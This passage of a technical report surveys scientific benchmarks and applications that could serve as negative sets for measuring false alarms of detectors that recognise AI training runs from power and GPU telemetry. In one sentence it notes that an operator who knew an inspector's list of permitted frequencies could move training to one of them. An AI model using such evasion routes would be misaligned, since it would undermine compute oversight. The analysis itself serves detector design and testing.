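- 2.5 points for a forest fitted to some types of disguised training and tested on another;
- 1.4 points for a forest fitted to all types of disguised training and tested on new model families.

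The paper does not give the false-alarm rates before the increase, so the total rates are unknown. The increases could be larger for scientific codes, because most of the recordings behind these figures repeat one kernel or one inference pass, where few deep dips are likely. A simulation that alternates between arithmetic and memory-bound work could produce many more, although the rule also checks each dip's frequency content and might reject some of them.

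### Simulated negatives

Kimpson and colleagues could base their simulated training on published measurements, but they had to design the inference model themselves. It starts from a constant load of half the peak power and adds three kinds of variation:

- random fluctuations from decode, at frequencies between 0.1 and 4 cycles per second;
- slower changes in the size of those fluctuations, because some models send different queries to different parts of the network;
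- prefill bursts of a tenth of a second, which arrive at random about every 12.5 seconds.

The researchers deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, so its power fluctuates more than that of training in the frequency band the detector searches. This noise makes it a hard negative, but its timing is easy to tell apart from training's because none of its three components has the regular rhythm the detector looks for. The researchers have not compared it with measured inference, and they point out that some real inference is periodic. For example, a company might use a group of servers only for prefill, or process a large batch of documents overnight.

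A tenth of the simulated datacentre's power capacity goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which train a finished model further. These runs also appear in the traces that count as negatives, so the detector's target is one dominant training run. The 1% false-positive rate therefore does not apply to a rule that covers training of any size.

The table below details the researchers' test on five workloads that resemble training, using thresholds that flag 1% of inference. The test's three decision rules use more information than the detector's single score, and they scored every training trace higher than every inference trace.

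| Simulated load | How the researchers made it | Traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training that discards its updates | Same as simulated training | 100% |
| Gradients without updates | Simulated training, with a power drop of about 5% in each cycle instead of 30% | 97–100% |
| Non-AI program in a loop | Simulated training, with half-second transitions between high and low power | 100% |
| GPU power controller | Square wave at 0.4 cycles per second | 100% |
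| Inference with periodic requests | Simulated inference, with power that rises and falls 0.9 times per second | 100% |

The first three results follow partly from the test design, because the researchers made those loads from the training model. The first load has the same power trace as training, so no detector that measures only power could tell them apart, and Kimpson later counted such runs as training. The last two results are more informative because neither load comes from the training model. They suggest that almost any strong, steady cycle in the right frequency band would cause a false alarm, even with a rule that makes no errors on ordinary inference.

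The power controller is based on a real effect. On a single Nvidia A100, the researchers measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the card's own power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under a constant load. A simulation with a varying load could presumably cause it too. The effect should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different cards do not run in step. The combined controller signal from *N* cards grows roughly with √N, while the signal from synchronised training grows with *N*. With 10,000 cards, the controller signal would therefore be about 100 times weaker relative to the training signal than with one card.

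That argument does not apply to large simulations, because their chips do run in step. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could keep a list of known harmless frequencies for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. This should work reasonably well for equipment that runs at a fixed frequency. It would be harder for scientific codes, because the length of a time step changes with the input and the number of chips. An operator who knew the list could also move training to a permitted frequency.

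The frequency of such false alarms would depend on how many real programs have a strong cycle in the band, and for how much of their running time. Measuring this requires recordings of real scientific codes.

### Earlier work on recognising programs

Researchers were identifying programs from hardware signals well before anyone proposed doing so to regulate AI. The data from some of this work do not always support its reputation for showing that machine learning is easy to distinguish from other computing.

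Rahman and Tajdari, for example, cite *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that detectors can separate machine learning from other work. The challenge used 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all of which trained neural networks. Contestants had to use 60 seconds of GPU telemetry to identify which of 26 networks was running. The best published baseline method was right 93% of the time, but its errors only confused one network with another. Because the data include no other kinds of job, they cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate for scientific computing or any other kind of work.

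The labelled jobs include a few networks from science, such as SchNet and DimeNet, which predict the properties of molecules, but these are also training workloads. Tang and colleagues planned to add conventional scientific applications and parts of MLPerf, which would have made the data much more useful for measuring false-positive rates.

The labelled jobs are a small part of the collection that *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes. The collection covers more than a million jobs, with GPU readings every tenth of a second. The recordings come from real users rather than test programs, and probably include many simulations. But the other jobs have no reliable labels, and Samsi and colleagues anonymised them to protect users' privacy. If a detector flagged one of them, testers would have no dependable way to check whether it was training.

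Rahman and Tajdari also cite a paper by Weakley and colleagues on classifying high-performance computing and machine-learning workloads from system telemetry. Its subject is closer than the MIT challenge's to the question of false positives on scientific workloads.

Two older studies did use scientific programs, but included no AI training for comparison. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help supercomputing centres notice misuse, such as a researcher mining cryptocurrency. Between 2015 and 2017, they used a sensor to measure the electricity supply of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while the servers ran 12 benchmark programs, 50 times each. Eight programs came from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of small codes derived from fluid dynamics. The other four imitate larger scientific applications. A random forest identified particular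 programs with precision of up to 97% and recall of up to 95%.

Copos and Peisert considered their 12 programs highly representative of scientific computing because the programs use the same common algorithms as real applications. They also noted that 10 to 50 applications typically account for 60–80% of the work at a computing centre. A negative set could therefore cover most of a centre's workload with a fairly short list of programs. But programs that share algorithms with real applications may not produce similar telemetry, and the recordings are of little use for testing a modern training detector because the servers had no GPUs.

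Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the approach on a single IBM server, again without GPUs. They measured six of the NAS programs with external power meters, using four runs of each program for fitting and two for testing. The macro-averaged F1 score was 98% for versions in which all the threads share one memory (OpenMP) and 85% for versions in which separate processes exchange messages (MPI). The MPI test was harder because the researchers also varied the number of processes. In both tests the classifier was fitted on every program, so the scores do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

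These results matter for false positives mainly because they show how much scientific programs differ from one another. If power measurements can distinguish a Fourier transform from a sparse matrix solver, a training detector may well flag one and not the other, and a single rate for "scientific computing" would hide the difference. The implementation can matter too, since Köhler and colleagues distinguished the OpenMP and MPI versions of the NAS programs with an F1 score of 88% in a preliminary test. A negative set should therefore specify each program's algorithm, its version, how it divides work among processors, and the input it runs on.

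## The candidate benchmark codes and what each contributes

Supercomputing centres have collected test programs for decades, mainly to compare machines before buying them. The collections range from single routines of a few lines to climate models with millions of lines. The programs most useful for measuring false positives have telemetry that resembles that of training. They may share any of four features with training: use of tensor cores (the units in a GPU that multiply small matrices), steady high power, a regular cycle of about a second, and collective communication, in which many chips exchange data and wait for one another.

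Nobody has published a training detector's results on most of these programs, so the evidence that a program resembles AI training is either a measurement of its telemetry or an inference from how it works.

### Linpack and HPL-MxP

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) is the benchmark used to rank the fastest supercomputers in the TOP500 list. It solves a dense system of *N* linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) by LU factorisation, which splits the coefficient matrix into a lower and an upper triangular matrix. This takes about ⅔*N*³ operations. On large problems, nearly all of them are part of matrix multiplications, as in AI training.

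HPL works through the matrix in strips, or panels, each *N_B* columns wide. At each step it factorises one panel, broadcasts the result to other processors, swaps rows and updates the rest of the matrix with a large multiplication. If the remaining matrix is *n* columns wide, then

operations in the update ≈ 2*n*²*N_B*

data to broadcast and swap ∝ *nN_B*

The arithmetic shrinks faster than the communication as *n* falls, so communication takes up a growing share of each step.

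Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, report this pattern from a run on 9,234 nodes of Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with six Intel GPUs per node. The machine sustained 1.012 exaflops (1.012 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) on a matrix 28.8 million columns wide, which implies a run of about 4.4 hours. Matrix multiplication dominated at first, but towards the end row swaps took longer than the arithmetic and throughput fell. But HPL has done seven-eighths of the work by the time the remaining matrix is half its original width. A detector that classifies short windows would therefore measure heavy, steady arithmetic for most of the run.

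Goto and colleagues measured time and throughput, not power, so the steady high power is an inference. The Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, uses average power during Linpack, but a detector needs a second-by-second record of power.

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as HPL but works mostly in low precision, then refines the answer until it reaches FP64 accuracy. On Aurora, it stores the matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, and the GPUs do most of the arithmetic in BF16 and 32-bit numbers (FP32). Aurora reached 11.64 exaflops on 9,500 nodes, 11.5 times its HPL figure. The gap is similar on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which reached 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP and 1.809 on HPL, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

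HPL-MxP directly tests any detector that counts operations by precision, because it does most of its arithmetic in the same number formats as training but does not update any neural network's weights.

Its rhythm may also resemble that of training. Dividing 2*N*²*N_B* by the average speed gives an estimate of how long the first steps take:

| | HPL on Aurora | HPL-MxP on Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix width, *N* | 28.8 million | 57.7 million |
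| Panel width, *N_B* | 384 | 1,536 |
| Estimated length of run | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Estimated length of first steps | 0.63 seconds | 0.88 seconds |
| Estimated steps per second at the start | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Kimpson and colleagues' datacentre detector searches for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. HPL starts near the top of that range and soon leaves it, because its steps get shorter as the matrix shrinks. HPL-MxP would stay in the range for about 80 minutes, or about 40 if the early steps run 20% faster than average. Its rate would also rise slowly, and the detector can follow a slowly drifting cycle.

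Power may not actually dip once per step. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of HPL for machines like Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It overlaps communication with computation, so the GPUs should spend less time idle. The Aurora version does the same. If the overlap works well, the power signal could be almost flat until late in the run. Testers can check this on a smaller cluster by choosing *N* and *N_B* to produce one-second steps.

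The implementation also affects telemetry. On Aurora, the HPL matrix is too big for the fast memory, so it stays in the processors' ordinary memory and data travel over the link to and from the GPUs. Frontier's version keeps the main update on the GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses traffic on that link as one of its nine signals, so the same benchmark could give it quite different inputs on the two machines.

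Both programs run on current accelerators and scale to the largest machines. Neither simulates a physical system, accesses memory irregularly or saves results to disk at regular intervals. They are also rare in everyday use, since centres mostly run them to test or rank a machine.

### HPCG, the memory-bound contrast

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a sparse system of equations in which each unknown depends only on its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. It works in FP64 and improves its answer over many iterations. In each iteration, processors exchange values along the borders of their regions and add up a few numbers across the whole machine.

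When running HPCG, processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. On LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the TOP500, HPCG reached 22.00 petaflops and HPL 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the machine's theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops. HPL reaches about 80% of that peak, and the HPCG result is 1% of the HPL result.

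HPCG probably draws less power than training and does not use tensor cores. Its iterations usually take a small fraction of a second, too short for a datacentre power meter to resolve. HPCG is probably an easy negative for most detectors, but a useful check on those that look for memory-bound phases, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, which has an extra rule for dips in current. HPCG alone would have few such dips because nearly all of it is memory-bound. A program that alternates between HPCG-like and HPL-like phases would be a harder test.

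### SPEChpc 2021

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes SPEChpc 2021, a set of nine medium-sized scientific programs. They cover:

- fluid flow (LBM and CloverLeaf)
- heat conduction (TeaLeaf)
- weather (miniWeather)
- the sun's magnetic field (POT3D)
- astrophysical gas (SPH-EXA)
- polymers (SOMA)
- radiation transport (Minisweep)
- a multigrid equation solver (HPGMG-FV)

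Most of the arithmetic is FP64. All nine run on GPUs through OpenACC or OpenMP, two standards for marking the parts of a program that an accelerator should run. The suite comes in four size classes:

| Size class | Programs | Memory | Processes | Memory per process at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 9 | 60 GB | 1–256 | 60 GB |
| Small | 9 | 480 GB | 64–1,024 | 7.5 GB |
| Medium | 6 | 4 TB | 256–4,096 | 16 GB |
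| Large | 6 | 14.5 TB | 2,048–32,768 | 7 GB |

The fixed rules and inputs make SPEChpc one of the easiest suites to reproduce. But with one process per GPU, the three larger classes would fill at most a fifth of an 80 GB GPU's memory. Large training runs usually fill much more, so a detector that measures memory use could reject these programs just because they use little memory, which wouldn't be true of a bigger simulation. Testers can reduce this problem by placing several processes on each GPU.

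SPEChpc also fixes the problem size within each class, so adding GPUs shortens each time step. A program that takes one second per cycle on 64 GPUs might take a tenth of a second on 1,000. Results should therefore state the number of GPUs as well as the class. The suite leaves out molecular dynamics, quantum chemistry and lattice field theory, which are three of the heaviest uses of scientific computing.

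### The exascale proxy applications

The Exascale Computing Project, a programme of the US Department of Energy, assembled a suite of proxy applications to help design its largest machines. Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2022), in *Preparing for the Future*, count 14 programs in it. They fall into roughly four groups:

| Kind of work | Programs | Likely use in a negative set |
|---|---|---|
| Grids and equation solvers | AMG, Laghos, miniAMR, Nekbone, SW4lite | Memory-bound phases, border exchanges and global sums |
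| Particles and radiation | ExaMiniMD, PICSARlite, thornado-mini, XSBench | Regular time steps in the first three, and random memory reads in XSBench |
| Quantum and Fourier methods | miniQMC, SWFFT | Dense arithmetic in miniQMC, and heavy exchange between all processors in SWFFT |
| Graphs, networks and storage | Ember, MACSio, miniVite | Irregular memory use, and long stretches with idle GPUs |

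A proxy isolates one or two behaviours of its parent application, so it is easier to tell why a detector failed. If a detector flags SWFFT but not AMG, the exchange of data between all processors is a likely cause. Most of these programs have GPU versions, but Ember and MACSio test communication and storage and give a GPU almost nothing to do, so including them would make a pooled false-positive rate misleadingly low.

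The suite's first release also contained CANDLE, a set of neural networks for cancer research. Testers should name the release they use and check it for training workloads.

Age is a practical problem. Matsuoka and colleagues found that some proxies relied on libraries or inputs behind dead links, and that many allowed little choice of problem size, memory or number of processes. They also reported that work on proxies had slowed. A tester also has to check that a proxy's telemetry resembles its parent's before using the proxy in the parent's place.

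### Collections of single kernels

The RAJA Performance Suite is a collection of small routines, called kernels, from Lawrence Livermore's simulation codes and from older benchmarks. In *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies*, McKinsey, Brink and Pearce (2026) ran 46 of them on an Nvidia H100. They measured how many instructions each kernel executed per second and how much data it moved at three levels of memory, then grouped kernels with similar results. About three-quarters of the kernels were memory-bound and the rest were compute-bound.

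The results depended heavily on problem size. With 268 MB of data, only seven kernels gave measurements within 5% of those from a larger problem. At 1 GB, 38 kernels did, but measurements for one of the others still changed by 72%. Kernel recordings from small inputs are therefore unreliable, even for a single GPU.

Kernels take little compute to run, and a collection of 46 covers more kinds of computation than the 24 that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. But each kernel repeats a single operation, and McKinsey and colleagues' measurements on one GPU include no communication between chips. A tester could partly correct this by chaining kernels into a loop, for example two seconds of matrix multiplication followed by one of sparse algebra. The tester would then learn which cycles trigger false alarms, but not how often those cycles occur in real programs.

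### Suites for choosing a supercomputer

When a computing centre buys a machine, it usually publishes programs that represent its users' work and asks vendors to predict or measure their speed. These suites contain full applications with documented inputs, which makes them probably the best single source for a negative set. They also contain AI training:

| Suite | Examples of scientific programs | Training workloads to label separately |
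|---|---|---|
| CORAL-2 (US Department of Energy laboratories) | HACC, LAMMPS, QMCPACK, Nekbone, AMG, Kripke | Deep Learning Suite |
| OLCF-6 (Oak Ridge) | LAMMPS, M-PSDNS, MILC, QMCPACK | FORGE, a language model |
| NERSC-10 (Lawrence Berkeley) | BerkeleyGW, LAMMPS, MILC, TOAST | DeepCAM |
| JUPITER (Jülich, Germany) | GROMACS, Amber, ICON, Quantum ESPRESSO, nekRS, Chroma | Megatron-LM, MMoCLIP, ResNet |

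Testers should not simply drop every program with "learning" in its description, because they could lose simulations that only call a trained network.

LAMMPS appears in three of the four suites, so merging them without removing duplicates would accidentally give molecular dynamics extra weight. The suites also differ in kind. CORAL-2, which has 21 benchmarks or sets of benchmarks by Matsuoka and colleagues' count, includes proxies, kernels, and memory and storage tests as well as full applications. The NERSC-10 suite consists of workflows, which run several programs one after another. These are useful because they include the pauses and changes of activity that single-program benchmarks leave out.

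Procurement inputs tend to be large, clean and well tuned, because they are meant to show what a machine can do. They leave out failed jobs, badly configured jobs and the many small jobs that fill a real machine.

### Full applications with measured telemetry

For a few production codes, published power measurements allow at least a rough comparison with training. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power use of scientific and AI workloads on AMD's MI300X, a datacentre GPU, every one to two milliseconds. It grouped programs with similar power use to predict how they would respond to limits on clock speed.

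Their method discards every reading below half the chip's rated power. It then calculates what share of the remaining readings falls into each power range and clusters workloads with similar shares. Three groups emerged:

| Group | Scientific programs | AI workloads |
|---|---|---|
| High-spike: mostly above the rated power | LAMMPS, LULESH (larger input), LSMS | ResNet-50 training on ImageNet, Stable Diffusion, some language-model inference |
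| Mixed | MILC (larger input), LULESH (smaller input) | LLaMA2-7B training, ResNet-50 training on smaller images |
| Low-spike: mostly below the rated power | MILC (smaller input) | Some language-model inference with small batches |

Some scientific codes draw power at levels similar to those of training, but the match is loose in places. Within the high-spike group, LAMMPS and ResNet-50 were the two workloads furthest apart. An inference workload matched more closely. When the researchers added the language model Qwen1.5-MoE, its nearest neighbour was the larger MILC run, at a distance of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means identical proportions.

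These groups reflect power levels but not rhythm, since shuffling a recording's readings would leave its group unchanged. For example, LSMS, which calculates the properties of materials, leaves its GPU close to idle most of the time, at about 170 watts, and runs short bursts of matrix inversion. It still falls into the high-spike group because the method ignores the idle readings.

The relevance of this resemblance depends on the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's first forest, which separates machine learning from other work, uses power levels, so LAMMPS could be a hard negative for it. Their second forest and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector don't use level features, so the groups are of little help in predicting how either would perform.

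**Molecular dynamics.** LAMMPS simulates materials atom by atom, while GROMACS and Amber mostly simulate proteins and other biological molecules. All three run on current GPUs and mix FP32 with FP64 or fixed-point arithmetic. Power should stay fairly steady because every time step does almost the same work. A step usually takes milliseconds, but it takes longer with more atoms per GPU, and LAMMPS can scale to billions of atoms. The standard inputs leave out neural-network force models, which use tensor cores more, so testers should add these as separate workloads.

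**Materials.** The Vienna Ab initio Simulation Package (VASP) calculates how electrons behave in a material. It starts from a guess, solves the equations for the electrons, uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats until the answer stops changing. Most of the computation is Fourier transforms and dense linear algebra.

Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction*, analysed 32,322 VASP jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with Nvidia A100 GPUs:

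| Measurement, one value per job | 10th percentile | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest GPU utilisation | 82% | – | 100% |
| Highest use of GPU memory | 10% | 22% | 34% |
| Average power per GPU | 107 W | – | 220 W |

An A100 in such a machine can draw up to 400 watts. Typical VASP jobs therefore use little memory and moderate power, and a detector that measures both should distinguish them from AI training fairly easily. High utilisation is weaker evidence than it appears, because each value is the job's peak, which a single busy moment can set.

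The data are also a limited guide to hard cases. The jobs used about 5,480 node-hours in total, an average of ten minutes on one node per job, so small calculations dominate the percentiles. Readings were ten seconds apart, too far apart to show a one-second cycle. A large VASP calculation on many nodes could look quite different, so testers should record one at a faster sampling rate.

**Lattice field theory.** MILC and Chroma simulate quarks and gluons on a four-dimensional grid. They spend most of their time solving sparse equations, much as HPCG does, with frequent sums across all processors. GPU versions often use 16-bit numbers for part of the solution and correct the result in higher precision. They scale to thousands of GPUs, although the global sums take longer at larger scales. The two MILC inputs that Jain and colleagues tested fell into different power groups, so a single recording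 could not represent MILC. A small lattice would probably be easy to distinguish from AI training, and a large one harder.

**Fluid dynamics.** M-PSDNS simulates turbulence with Fourier transforms over the whole grid. Each transform needs data from every part of the grid, so the GPUs exchange nearly all of their data several times per time step. Jain and colleagues classed M-PSDNS as compute-intensive in a small test on A100s, in FP32. On thousands of GPUs, the exchanges probably take up a large share of the time, and power should fall whenever the GPUs wait for data, producing the same alternation between high and low power as data-parallel training. NekRS, another fluid code, exchanges data mainly between neighbouring regions. Its power should dip less, and many of its pauses would come from global sums in its solvers.

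**Climate and weather.** Matsuoka and colleagues describe climate models as millions of lines of code containing many algorithms that run in parallel or in sequence. The German-led model ICON and a high-resolution version of the US model E3SM both run on GPUs. They use mainly FP64, and memory speed limits much of their work, so they probably draw less power than training does.

The rhythm could still be very similar to that of training. A global model that simulates 100 days of weather per day, in time steps of 100 seconds, completes one step a second. Models also calculate radiation less often than air movement, which adds a slower cycle. The work varies with where clouds are, so the length of a step may drift, as it does in training. None of this appears in a short run of a single component, such as miniWeather in SPEChpc. A climate recording should include the full atmosphere model, its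 radiation scheme and the periodic writing of results to disk.

### Inference, rendering and cryptocurrency mining

A general negative set also needs the workloads that fill commercial datacentres. Inference is essential because it uses the same models, number formats and tensor cores as training, and Kimpson's test showed that a detector can flag all prompt processing as training. Rendering loads the GPU unevenly, with pauses between frames or scenes. Mining keeps a GPU busy with integer arithmetic at high, steady power, so it tests whether a detector relies too heavily on power.

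Cryptocurrency mining, rendering and inference can't stand in for scientific computing, where a simulation on 5,000 GPUs makes all of them advance one calculation together. Miners' GPUs work independently, and a rendering cluster usually gives each machine its own frame. Inference on a large model involves collective communication, but normally within a small group of chips, and users' requests influence its timing.

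### The likely hard negatives

Tensor-core activity would help a detector less than its association with AI suggests. On the A100 and H100, tensor cores also perform FP64 matrix multiplication, so HPL and parts of VASP use them. The counter that Oztop and colleagues describe records the share of time in which any tensor unit is active, regardless of number format. A detector that added this signal would still have trouble distinguishing HPL from AI training. A detector that could distinguish number formats would rule out HPL but not HPL-MxP. Some newer Nvidia libraries can build FP64 results from many low-precision multiplications, which would make ordinary linear algebra look more like AI.

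Matrix multiplication alone doesn't necessarily cause false alarms, since Kimpson's classifier raised none on it. But Kimpson had fitted the classifier to the same kinds of programs, and the test lasted only 0.95 hours, so the true rate could still be as high as 3.2 alarms an hour.

Steady high power is the best-documented resemblance to AI training, because Jain and colleagues measured it in LAMMPS and LULESH. It is also one of the least specific, since mining draws steady high power too. A regular cycle in power draw is a more serious problem for detectors that use a building's power meter, but no published recording shows how strong the cycle is in a real climate or turbulence code.

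Training and the benchmarks use collective communication differently, but whether this helps a detector depends on what its sensors measure of the network. Training adds up gradients for the whole model, often many gigabytes per step, while HPCG and MILC add up a few numbers. A byte count would easily distinguish those two from training, but it would be much less useful for M-PSDNS, which moves nearly its whole data set. Rahman and Tajdari report that their detector learned to recognise the traffic of two collective operations common in large training runs. None of their nine counters measures the links between GPUs directly, so the detector must have relied on side effects, such as changes in power and utilisation while chips wait. Simulations that wait for large exchanges may produce similar side effects.

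On this evidence, four kinds of workload deserve priority. HPL-MxP shares the most features with training, although a regulator with a compute threshold could clear it afterwards. The three-hour Aurora run took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold. Turbulence codes such as M-PSDNS come next because of their large exchanges. Climate and fluid codes belong on the list when their time steps last between about 0.6 and 3 seconds, the datacentre detector's band. The fourth kind is molecular dynamics with neural-network forces. Variational weather assimilation and full-waveform inversion also belong on the list, but testers would have to obtain them separately from the standard suites above.

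In the table, M marks a resemblance or difference based on published measurements of the program, and I marks one inferred from how the program works.

| Family | Number format | Tensor-core use | Steady high power | Regular period | Collective communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | FP64 | Yes, on A100 and H100 (I) | Yes, until late in the run (I) | At least 1.6 steps a second on Aurora (I) | Broadcasts and row swaps, dominant late in the run (M) |
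| HPL-MxP | BF16, FP32 and FP64 | Yes (I) | Yes, until late in the run (I) | 1.1 to 1.7 steps a second for up to 80 minutes on Aurora (I) | Broadcasts of panels (I) |
| HPCG | FP64 | No (I) | Probably lower than training (I) | Yes, but usually too fast for a building's meter (I) | Frequent small sums (I) |
| SPEChpc 2021 | Mostly FP64 | Little (I) | Varies by program (I) | Yes, depending on size class and number of GPUs (I) | Mostly border exchanges and small sums (I) |
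| Exascale proxies | Mostly FP64 | Little (I) | Varies by program (I) | In most of the simulations (I) | Heavy in SWFFT, none in XSBench's main loop (I) |
| RAJA kernels | Mostly FP64 | Little (I) | Possible in the quarter that are compute-bound (I) | Only if testers chain kernels (I) | None on a single GPU (I) |
| Molecular dynamics | FP32, FP64 or fixed-point | Mainly with neural-network forces (I) | Yes, in LAMMPS (M) | Yes, usually milliseconds per step (I) | Border exchanges and small sums (I) |
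| VASP | Mostly FP64 | In dense linear algebra (I) | No, in typical jobs (M) | Slow cycles of varying length (I) | Large exchanges for Fourier transforms (I) |
| Lattice field theory | 16-bit, FP32 and FP64 | Little (I) | Similar to LLaMA2 training on the larger MILC input (M) | Yes, with fast solver iterations (I) | Frequent small sums (I) |
| Fluid dynamics | FP32 or FP64 | Little (I) | Possible, as M-PSDNS is compute-intensive in a small test (I) | Yes, a second or more per step in large runs (I) | Very large exchanges in M-PSDNS (I) |
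| Climate and weather | Mostly FP64 | Little (I) | Probably lower than training (I) | Yes, about a second per step in some set-ups (I) | Border exchanges and small sums (I) |

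## How closely proxy applications resemble the codes they stand for

Proxy applications appeal to people who build test suites because most are open source, much smaller than the codes they represent and easy to move between machines. *What's New in Proxy Apps* (Richards, 2019) counted more than 50 that could be installed with Spack, a package manager for supercomputers. Sometimes a proxy is the only option because the full code is restricted. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents* (Richards, Aaziz and colleagues, 2021) left out BLAST, one of the codes that the proxy Laghos represents, because it is export-controlled.

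Developers wrote proxy applications mainly to help design and choose computers, so most comparisons with the parent codes cover speed and processor use. For a false-positive test, the telemetry over time must also match, including the power level, the length and depth of any cycle, memory use and pauses. Two programs can run at the same speed with the same mix of instructions and still differ in all of these.

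A proxy gives the right false-positive rate if the detector never flags either it or its parent code, even if the two barely resemble each other. It would therefore be most useful to compare the detector's scores on the two programs, but no published study appears to have done so. The existing evidence comes mostly from hardware counters, which record events such as instructions and memory accesses.

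### Two measures of similarity

A program's counter readings form a vector, with one number per counter. Richards and colleagues compare two programs, *x* and *y*, by the angle θ between their vectors:

cos θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

Cosine similarity compares a proxy application with the code it stands for by the angle between their vectors of event counts. A value of 1 (an angle of 0°) means that the counts are in identical proportions, and 0 (90°) means that the programs have no counted events in common. The measure does not depend on the length of the vectors, so it compares proportions but not intensity.

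McKinsey and colleagues use Euclidean distance instead. They first standardise each counter by subtracting its mean *mᵢ* across all the programs and dividing by its standard deviation *sᵢ*. For counters that vary by several orders of magnitude, they take logarithms beforehand. The distance is then

d(x, y) = √Σ(zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(y))², where zᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

A distance of 0 means identical readings, and there is no upper limit. McKinsey and colleagues rejected cosine similarity because it would misclassify some of their measurements, such as the percentage of time a processor spends waiting for memory.

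An invented example shows how far the two measures can disagree:

| Billions per second | Code A | Code B | Standard deviation across the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 800 | 410 | 200 |
| Level-1 cache accesses | 240 | 118 | 60 |
| Level-2 cache accesses | 100 | 52 | 25 |
| Main memory accesses | 60 | 29 | 15 |

The cosine similarity between A and B is 0.9999, an angle of 0.7°, although A does everything about twice as fast as B. The standardised distance, without logarithms, is √(1.95² + 2.03² + 1.92² + 2.07²), or about 4.0, so by this measure the two codes are far apart.

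If an idle GPU draws 100 watts and any further power is proportional to these rates, B draws about 350 watts when A draws 600. A detector that relies on power levels could flag A and not B, even though their cosine similarity is almost perfect.

Cosine similarity also gives little weight to counters with small values. If A's memory accesses fell from 60 to 6 billion per second, the angle between the old and new versions would be only 3.7°, while the standardised distance would be 3.6.

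Neither measure captures timing, because both use averages over the run. A code C could run at A's rates for half a second, wait half a second for other GPUs, and repeat. Its average rates would be half of A's, so its angle from A would be 0° and its distance from B only 0.1. But B draws a steady 350 watts, while C would switch between 600 and 100 watts once a second. That cycle is within the band that Kimpson and colleagues search for signs of training, so their detector could flag a cluster running C and ignore one running B.

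Jain and colleagues grouped applications by power using cosine similarities between histograms of power readings. These similarities reflect intensity, but they too ignore timing. The power groups did not match the groups based on counters. LAMMPS, LULESH and LSMS fell into the same power group, although their counters showed LAMMPS to be compute-intensive, LSMS memory-intensive and LULESH a mixture. Jain and colleagues measured power on AMD chips and counters on Nvidia chips, so the hardware may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a proxy that matches its parent's counters may not match its power.

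### Eight pairs on CPUs and two on GPUs

Richards and colleagues made the largest comparison of proxies with their parents for the Exascale Computing Project. They collected about 700 counters for eight pairs on Intel Skylake and IBM Power9 CPUs, using 128 cores on four nodes. Proxy and parent solved the same problem where possible. The researchers called angles of up to 22° similar and angles above 30° dissimilar, but acknowledged that they had chosen these limits themselves.

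| Proxy and parent | Angle on CPUs (both kinds combined) | Angle on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| PICSARlite and PICSAR | 2° | – |
| Nekbone and Nek5000 | 5° | – |
| miniVite and Vite | 9° | – |
| ExaMiniMD and LAMMPS | 13° | 33° |
| SW4lite and SW4 | 13° | 53° |
| miniQMC and QMCPACK | 15° | – |
| SWFFT and HACC | 21° | – |
| XSBench and OpenMC | 58° | – |

Richards and colleagues concluded that six of the eight proxies aligned well with their parents on CPUs. The exceptions were miniQMC, which diverged from its parent on the IBM processor, and XSBench, which reproduces only one memory-heavy part of OpenMC. SWFFT was among the six, but in the combined data it was closer to five other programs than to its parent, HACC.

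A match between a proxy and the code it stands for is also weak evidence of resemblance if unrelated programs match just as well. On the Intel processor, the mix of instructions was almost the same across the whole collection, including unrelated programs, while on the IBM processor it varied more. The researchers suspected that this was because Intel's counters recorded floating-point work in less detail.

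The GPU results matter most for training detectors, and they are much worse than the CPU results. Richards and colleagues tested only two pairs, on a single Nvidia V100 with just over 100 counters, and both were dissimilar. LAMMPS was 33° from its own proxy but only 13° from SW4lite, an earthquake proxy. The researchers described these results as very preliminary and did not know the cause. The results show that a good match on CPUs may not carry over to GPUs, but two pairs are too few to show that GPU proxies are generally poor.

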